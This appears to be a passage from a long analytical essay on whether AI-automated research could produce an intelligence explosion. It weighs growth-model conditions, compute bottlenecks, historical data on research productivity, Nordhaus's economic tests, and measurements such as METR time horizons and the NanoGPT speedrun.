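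The condition changes if AI does not raise the amount of research effort. Growth can then speed up only through $A^{-\beta}$, which requires $\beta$ to be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. This is the condition for infinite progress that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave in *Artificial intelligence and economic growth*, the paper that founded the economic literature on the subject. Davidson and Houlden (2025) explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their own condition differs because better software feeds back into research effort in their model. Hardly anyone expects $\beta$ to be negative, because people alone could then set off an explosion. Whether AI could set one off therefore depends heavily on how much research effort rises when machine researchers become plentiful.

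### Whether compute holds the researchers back

AI research needs thought, but it also needs compute to try ideas out. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers and no new chips, each researcher would have a thousandth of the compute. Whether the extra minds would still be useful depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, and combine labour $L$ and research compute $K$ as

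$$E = \left[\alpha L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $E = L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 10,000, research effort rises about 2,550-fold with $\sigma = 2$ and 100-fold with $\sigma = 1$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ it doesn't quite double, and no amount of further labour would raise it past 2.

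Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this does to the condition for an explosion when compute stays fixed and AI can fully replace human researchers. In the notation used here:

| Substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Strong ($\sigma > 1$) | $\lambda > \beta$ |
| Intermediate ($\sigma = 1$) | $\alpha\lambda > \beta$ |
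| Weak ($\sigma < 1$) | $\beta < 0$ |

With weak substitution, research effort soon reaches its ceiling, and the condition becomes the one Aghion, Jones and Jones gave. The acceleration then stops, however clever or numerous the machines are, unless ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They then tried to measure $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Here $\sigma$ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when the relative price of labour rises by 1%. Computing became much cheaper in those years and researchers became more expensive, so if compute can replace labour, companies should have given each researcher much more of it. The estimate was 2.58, which indicates strong substitution.

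But testing an idea on a model as large as the latest ones took far more compute in 2024 than in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments had become more expensive even though chips had become cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

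The same dataset therefore supports both an explosion and a complete halt. It has 27 observations, one for each company and year, and its least reliable figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. The exact ratio makes no difference to $\sigma$ if it never changed. But if it did change, the second estimate of $\sigma$ could be badly wrong, since it assumes in effect that the number of large experiments stayed constant.

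I don't think more data of this kind would settle the matter, because the disagreement is about whether small experiments can teach researchers what they need to know. If researchers can learn enough from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments, and machines that got better at extrapolating from small tests would ease the bottleneck. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, considered both the compute that experiments require and the months it takes to train a new system, and found possible workarounds for each. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. This doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because an algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also lets the company train a model twice as demanding, so the number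 of experiments at the largest size stays the same. The workaround helps only if researchers keep experimenting at a fixed size.

Modellers often use the intermediate case, $\sigma = 1$, partly because it is easy to work with, but they still have to choose $\alpha$, the share of the work done by thinking. Davidson and Houlden's median figures imply 0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for research across the whole economy, since about 70% of American spending on research and development goes on labour. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.35$, progress would accelerate if $\alpha$ were 0.7 and slow down if it were 0.5.

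### Putting numbers in

Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and lead to very fast progress without additional chips. Davidson and Houlden simulated this. Their simulation begins when a company has AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute then stays fixed, and only the software improves.

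Their central parameter is $r = \alpha\lambda/\beta$, the number of times that software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. They estimate that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that the probability of acceleration is about 60%. They also assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches a limit, and that $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If $r$ starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those orders of magnitude, so acceleration ends fairly early.

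The acceleration is also gradual. With their medians of 0.5 for $\alpha$ and 0.6 for $\lambda$, an $r$ of 1.2 makes each doubling only about 3% shorter than the last. Most of the speed-up comes at the start, because they assume that the arrival of the machine researchers immediately makes software progress about eight times as fast (with a range of 2 to 32). They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so eight years' worth of software progress in one year is equivalent to four years of AI progress at the recent pace, even without further acceleration.

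Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60% that the process will compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it will compress at least ten. The initial jump accounts for much of the 60%. Compressing ten years into one generally also requires returns to stay favourable for a long time. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

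Cunningham and colleagues asked a more immediate question, whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI capabilities growing ever faster without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Three things have to multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. (This is $\lambda/\beta$ again.) Both have roughly tripled every year, so they use a value of 1.
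- The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests, and take a value of about 6.5.
- The effect of capability on research, meaning the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. Almost no evidence exists for this one.

Since $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$, the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. The authors made a rough estimate of the actual gain using Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold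 would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overstate their own productivity. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only a little over 4%. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the recent value to be higher. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way but could start in the near future.

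Even the negative half of that conclusion depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate, for the whole training process, of a tenfold gain each year. Putting that figure into the same formula raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is less than 9%. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

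The calibration also omits money. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. The fuller version of the model adds the strengths of these economic loops to that of the software loop, and the total has to exceed 1. On the rough figures above, the software loop is about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply more than 0.4. Nobody has estimated them well enough to say whether they do. They would also be slower than the software loop, like the late neutrons in Fermi's pile, because it takes time to raise money and build data centres.

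### Parameters that move

Every condition in these models describes the strength of a loop at one moment. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ today, the equation gives infinity only if $\lambda$ is assumed to stay above $\beta$. Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why a loop might weaken as it runs.

AI may be good at improving only some parts of the software. The parts it cannot improve would then limit overall progress, as in the arithmetic that Thorstad took from Aghion. The result would be a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Someone watching in the early months might mistakenly expect it to continue. The acceleration would resume if AI learned to improve the remaining parts too.

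The benefit of better algorithms may also depend on the scale of the hardware. There is evidence that many past improvements worked best in very large training runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute, and further progress requires more chips. This pattern may be an effect of past incentives. Companies that kept getting more compute looked for algorithms that suited it, and a machine told to improve itself on fixed hardware might find a different kind.

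People may also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. In its model, technical progress both increases the amount of AI research that a unit of compute provides and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share stayed fixed, getting more research from each unit of compute would eventually achieve very little, for the same reason that labour achieves little without compute. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments, so meeting its condition would not be enough for an explosion.

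A parameter can also rise over time. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A loop measured at 0.6 this year might therefore be measured at 1.1 a few years later, even if the equation stays the same. This possibility is the best reason to keep measuring the loop, and it means that no single measurement can settle whether there will be an explosion.

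### What doubles when capability doubles

In most of these models, $A$ measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the compute needed to train an AI model to a given standard. If $A$ doubles, training the same model takes half as much compute, but this doesn't directly show how intelligent the next model will be.

Davidson and Houlden say that software doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI improves in some other way that speeds up research by as much. They therefore have to estimate how many extra copies a smarter model is worth. Evidence from small machine-learning experiments and from studies of how productivity differs between people leads them to double their estimate of $r$. Without this step, their other adjustments would leave $r$ below 1, and in their median case progress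 would slow down from the beginning.

The choice of scale matters here too, as it did for Chalmers's minimum step. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index, so in the middle row of the table of doublings, efficiency grows a thousandfold in ten years while the score rises by the same amount every year. Whether people would experience this as an explosion depends on what an additional point lets a machine do. The choice of scale does not affect whether the loop sustains itself, because the two effects involving capability are multiplied together and the units cancel.

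Accelerating self-improvement may give a machine only certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. They think an acceleration confined to work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. The condition $\lambda > \beta$ could then hold for years while machines remained mediocre at much of what people do. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass people at everything, but none of these equations includes a term for breadth of ability.

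## The historical record of research, computing and economic growth

The growth equation gives a definite answer only with values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and until recently these could be estimated only from research done by people. That record bears on two of the likelihood conditions: that each gain outweighs the rising difficulty of the next, and that compute, experiments and energy do not severely slow the process. Some writers have used the past more directly, by fitting a curve to it and extrapolating.

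### Curves fitted to the past

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve on which world population becomes infinite in 2026. The curve was a hyperbola, so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. Thorstad, who uses the curve as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the actual population as 1.6 billion in 1900 and 4 billion in 1975. A simple hyperbola that passes through 4 billion in 1975 and becomes infinite in 2026 also gives 1.6 billion for 1900, matching the actual figure. But it gives 8 billion for about 2000 and 16 billion for about 2013. The actual population reached 8 billion only in 2022, and in 2019 the United Nations projected about 11 billion for 2100.

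More people could produce more food and more inventions, which could support more people. The population curve failed because this feedback loop weakened when people who could afford more children began to have fewer. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thinks that population growth plausibly drove the past acceleration of the economy too, and doesn't expect it to continue. An intelligence explosion would have a similar loop with machines in place of people, but anyone with enough computers can copy a machine, so the population curve is poor evidence that the machine loop would fail. It does show that a curve can fit past data well even when the loop behind it is about to weaken.

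Kurzweil's best-known plot shows how much computation a thousand dollars could buy over the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017), includes a similar series, in which the cost of a standard computation falls by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Kurzweil argued that each technology eventually reaches its limits and a new one then takes over, so computing as a whole keeps improving exponentially. His plot covers five technologies, and the four transitions between them are limited evidence for a law.

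Floridi makes the general objection with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, and if the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet within 6,000. His point is that growth which looks exponential may be the start of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. In the standard S-curve, a quantity $x$ with a ceiling $M$ grows at the rate

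$$g\left(1 - \frac{x}{M}\right).$$

When $x$ is a tenth of the way to its ceiling, its growth rate is still nine-tenths of its initial rate. Someone who can measure growth only to within 10% could not tell whether the ceiling is ten times the present level or a million times.

The possibility that growth will flatten into an S-curve is a good reply to anyone who treats the growth curve as proof of an intelligence explosion. But it doesn't show where growth would level off, and if that happened far above human intelligence, machines would still leave people behind as Good described.

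Continued growth in computing speed may not produce the results people expect. Nordhaus estimated the brain's capacity at $10^{18}$ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 reached $93 \times 10^{15}$, and top speeds had been growing by 82% a year, a rate that would bring them to his estimate in about four years. Nordhaus wrote that it would take until 2017, which looks like a slip. The first machine on the standard ranking to pass the mark did so in 2022, slightly later than that rate implied, but its speed alone did not make it intelligent. Nordhaus had not expected it to, since he regarded speed as raw material for scientists to work with.

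His figures for energy are more encouraging. The early computer ENIAC needed about 55 watts for each operation per second, while a desktop computer of 2017 needed about 75 watts for $10^{13}$ operations per second. The energy per operation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion. This makes energy less likely to be a fixed limit on thinking, though total consumption can still rise if computer use grows faster than efficiency.

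### More researchers for every doubling

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, held for decades partly because companies kept hiring more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort rose substantially while productivity per researcher fell sharply across industries, products and firms.

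Thorstad bases much of his case against an explosion on such data. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are deeper and harder to fool. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad grants that machines would be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge. But he thinks the main difficulty is that the remaining discoveries are harder to make, for machines as well as people, and that even a small decline in productivity becomes a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

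However, research effort also compounds. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If each doubling of density had also doubled research effort, as might happen if the chips did the research, each doubling would have come sooner than the last.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes the simple ratio of growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues used for the return to research. This return has to exceed 1 for a loop to accelerate. For chips it is about 5. For the whole American economy it is about 0.27, because total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%. Total factor productivity is the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital do not explain.

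Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only the second ratio implies a loop that slows down. Thorstad's fishing argument therefore doesn't settle the second condition, which depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast machine research would grow.

The ratio for chips doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen either. Engineers used computers to design chips throughout the period without setting off an explosion, since people still had to do much of the work. Denser chips also don't automatically make machines better at research. Thorstad also notes that most forecasters thought Moore's law had already ended or would end within the decade, so high returns in the past don't rule out a physical limit.

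### What the data can identify

These ratios are less precise than they look. Erdil and colleagues took the American figures from Bloom and colleagues and fitted the growth equation to them, allowing for random variation. Their best estimate of the return to research was 0.245, close to the simple ratio, but the standard error was 17.4. In 6 of the 100 simulated samples they used to measure the uncertainty, $\lambda$ was negative, which would mean that hiring researchers slows progress. When they left those samples out, the estimate was 0.251 and the standard error fell to 0.056.

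The precision therefore comes largely from an assumption that research effort helps. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes it hard to separate the effect of having more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. For that purpose, 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not reject, at the usual significance level, the hypothesis that the number of researchers made no difference ($p = 0.13$).

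Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who trusts the estimate must have independent reasons to think that this measure of research is the right one. They don't claim that research has no effect on productivity, which hardly anyone believes. Their conclusion weakens Thorstad's evidence but doesn't support the opposite view, because a believer in rapid growth would have to rely on the same data.

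Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not add up the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it. In computer chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the first number can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and using it then produces a lower estimate of the return to research.

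As one of their tests of software research, Erdil and colleagues tracked the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They converted its rating into efficiency, treating about 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of computer speed. Most of its progress came in small steps, but it made a large jump in 2020, when developers introduced neural networks. A statistical model that allows only small random changes can give a biased estimate when progress includes a jump like this. Erdil and colleagues therefore considered models with occasional jumps, and found that the exact choice of model substantially affects the estimated return.

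They also warn that software may improve partly because researchers have more computing power for experiments. Someone who counts only researchers will then credit them with progress that came from the extra computing power. For AI, this mistake would affect both conditions, making the return to research look higher and the need for compute look smaller.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked whether the economy as a whole showed signs of approaching a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar assets. If information capital can easily replace labour, it gradually comes to do most of the production. The economy then consists mostly of information capital that produces more information capital, and growth accelerates.

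In his example, labour stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, which means capital replaces labour fairly easily. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Capital eventually receives almost all income, but wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200% a year in year 80, because labour receives a tiny share of an enormous total.

The 2017 version of his paper tests this model against American data:

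| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | An elasticity close to 1, which the data cannot distinguish from 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was only 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | A rise of nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, which would reach 80% around 2100 | Positive |
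| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | A slow fall overall, with modest rises for information capital | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | A rising share, but more than a century from dominance | Positive |
| Productivity rises outside information technology, even if official figures miss gains inside it | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

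Nordhaus also looked at 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 onwards. Overall growth would speed up if people spent a rising share of their income on the goods that improved fastest. Instead, their spending shifted slightly away from those goods, which reduced growth by about 0.1% a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The final article, Nordhaus (2021), has the same title. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, which links to it, summarizes the tests, including two that are not in the table. If a singularity were approaching, capital should become very cheap and wage growth should accelerate, but the price of capital other than computers was falling slowly and wage growth was slowing.

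These results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by the middle of the 2010s, but weaker evidence about later decades. In Nordhaus's example, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive, so early tests for acceleration might show very little. His dates for the two positive tests also come from extrapolating past trends, which he called a primitive exercise, and they assume that those trends won't speed up as his model predicts.

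The tests also concern a different process from Good's. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model includes no machine that gets better at designing machines. AI research could speed up inside a few companies long before it affected national statistics, so slow economic growth would not rule out such a speedup. But Nordhaus's tests would be a fair way to check a claim that the machines had already transformed production.

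### How fast AI software improves

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows are the closest thing to a historical record of $A$ for AI itself. They range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, which means that the compute needed for a given result halves roughly every eight months at the lower rate and every two months at the higher rate.

Much of the difference comes from which stages of training the estimates include. Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold figure, which researchers at Epoch AI published in 2024, for the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Companies have since made large gains in later stages, for example by rewarding models for correct answers, so estimates for the whole process tend to be higher.

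The sixtyfold figure, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls. A company that is catching up can train a small model on a larger one's answers or copy methods that others paid to discover. The leading company cannot extend its lead in either way.

The method of measurement also matters, and Erdil and colleagues describe two. The first is to fix a test and a passing score, then record how much compute later systems need to pass. This is simple, but a narrow test may become easy while a broader one does not. The second is to fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and other inputs, then attribute any performance the inputs do not explain to better software. This gives a single average but requires simplifying assumptions.

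Because most tests become too easy within a few years, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never been given the same test. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but, in their view, broadly consistent with them.

The choice of estimate greatly affects the growth equation. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, sixtyfold progress would raise the return to research from 1 to about 3.7. The higher estimate is probably the wrong one for an intelligence explosion, because it includes the benefit of copying a better model, and a machine trying to design something better than itself would have no such model to copy.

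### The faster rise since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests in a similar way. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, Epoch estimates test difficulty and model ability together from results in coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Such an acceleration would be expected early in an intelligence explosion, but it could also have other causes. Around the same time, companies began training models to reason at length before they answer, spent much more on compute, and gave their engineers AI tools for writing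 code. Ho and colleagues say that their method can detect a rapid acceleration without assuming how capabilities depend on time or training compute. But the index records only how well models perform, so finding the cause of an acceleration requires separate data on compute, staff and the use of AI in research.

The pace since then suggests a one-time increase in speed more than a continuing acceleration. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. A loop that met the condition for an explosion should keep speeding up, though two years may be too short to detect a gradual acceleration.

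### Research by people, with growing budgets

Almost all this evidence comes from periods when research budgets and computing power were both growing. Chip companies hired more engineers as they bought better equipment, and AI companies added staff and computing power together. The record therefore contains little about what happens when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold but the supply of computers stays the same, the case that matters most for a software explosion.

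Machine researchers might also have a different $\lambda$. A thousand copies of one system could waste less effort by sharing their results immediately, but they might also all think of the same experiment. Data on human scientists, who differ from one another and communicate slowly, cannot show which effect would be stronger.

Nordhaus uses airline pilots to illustrate why the last human worker may matter more than all the others. Reducing the number of pilots in a cockpit from two to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. In research, computers have mostly brought the first kind of change, in which each scientist gets more done but the work still requires a scientist.

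## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

Good's inference is about research done by machines, not the human research in the historical record. Since about 2024, AI systems have done enough research for researchers to measure their performance on timed tasks, on small research projects and in the daily work of the companies that build them. The results bear most directly on whether machines can surpass the best human designers, but also provide some evidence about whether gains outweigh the rising difficulty of research and whether compute limits it.

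### Code, research and progress

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A company can write more code without doing more research, though, and even more research may not speed up progress.

Suppose that writing code took 30% of the time in a research project and that AI makes it eight times as fast. The other 70% takes as long as before, so a project needs about 74% of the original time, and the company does 1.36 times as much research. If researchers also duplicate some of one another's work, with the $\lambda$ of 0.6 from the growth equation, progress becomes only $1.36^{0.6} \approx 1.2$ times as fast. The 30% is an invented figure, and it is generous to count all the extra code as useful.

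Anthropic has already met the first of these limits. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Discussing its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says that the amount of code is easy to count, but nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress. It adds that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

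### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

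$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}},$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $s$ measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is a half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/s}$, or a quarter of $h$ if $s = 1$. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

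METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, but gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

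METR needs enough tasks that an agent cannot do to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the confidence interval for its horizon was 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. With so few failures, the estimate also depends more on how METR analyses the data. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

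METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

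Even a perfectly measured horizon would have a problem of scale like the one in Chalmers's argument. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though the straight line fits well elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed most of the flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of about 40 minutes. Some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the scale, but this would not explain the growth since then.

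The tasks also differ from ordinary work because each is self-contained and a program can score the result. The people METR times do not know the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who wrote the surrounding code could do. METR has found that agents do much worse when a person judges their work as a whole. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and he concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because a system that can finish a self-contained twelve-hour programming task can do things that a system limited to four-minute tasks cannot. But nobody can tell from the time horizon how much of a research job an AI system could take over.

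### Making a model train faster

Speeding up the training of another AI model is close to the task Good had in mind. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026.

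METR set a similar problem and measured a much smaller improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR had six AI models start from the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

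Much of the difference comes from the starting points. Code that few people have tried to speed up contains a lot of waste that a competent programmer can quickly remove. In the speedrun, volunteers had already found the easy improvements by the 78th record. The speedrun is the better model of an intelligence explosion, because an AI that designs its successor has to improve on the best methods its makers already use. Anthropic's test is better evidence that the systems are improving, because scores on the same task rose 17-fold in under a year.

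METR also compared the costs of human and AI work. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each step, it concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% of speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI system is more cost-effective only below that budget. The six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, so even the best was more cost-effective only up to about the amount a person would need for a 1% speed-up.

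The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. This result is modest, but AI could speed up research even without producing good ideas. Human contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and a system that tested such ideas with little human effort could save them much of that time.

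### Choosing what to study

Anthropic tested research judgement by comparing the next step a model proposed at points in past research sessions with the step the person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Picking the next step in a project someone else has set up is easier than deciding which project is worth doing, so this test covers only part of what researchers mean by judgement.

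The systems did worse on broader tasks. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they were well placed to judge, though they may have set a high standard. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training may explain part of the gap between coding and judgement. Companies improve their models by rewarding them for correct answers, which works well when a program can check the answer in seconds. It works much less well for choosing a research direction, because finding out whether the choice was right can take months. If that remains true, judgement will limit the loop for longer than engineering will.

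### Trials with people

Tests of AI systems working alone cannot measure how much those systems help people. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Before the trial they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

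The slowdown occurred with the tools of early 2025 and among programmers who already knew their code very well, so we can infer little from it about the systems of late 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed matters more, because companies still rely on their employees' estimates. In its review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, METR cited this earlier research as one reason the company's staff survey provided little evidence. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

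METR began a follow-up later in 2025, and the newer data it described in February 2026 pointed towards a speed-up. But many programmers declined to take part, or held back some tasks, because they no longer wanted to work without AI. They probably held back the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial would understate its benefit. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, which makes the best kind of evidence about them harder to collect.

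### What the companies report

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The figure is based on who typed the code, regardless of who had the idea. If a researcher spends a week designing an experiment and Claude then writes all the code for it, the experiment counts as fully automated on this measure.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, so such a system is far from a machine that designs its successor.

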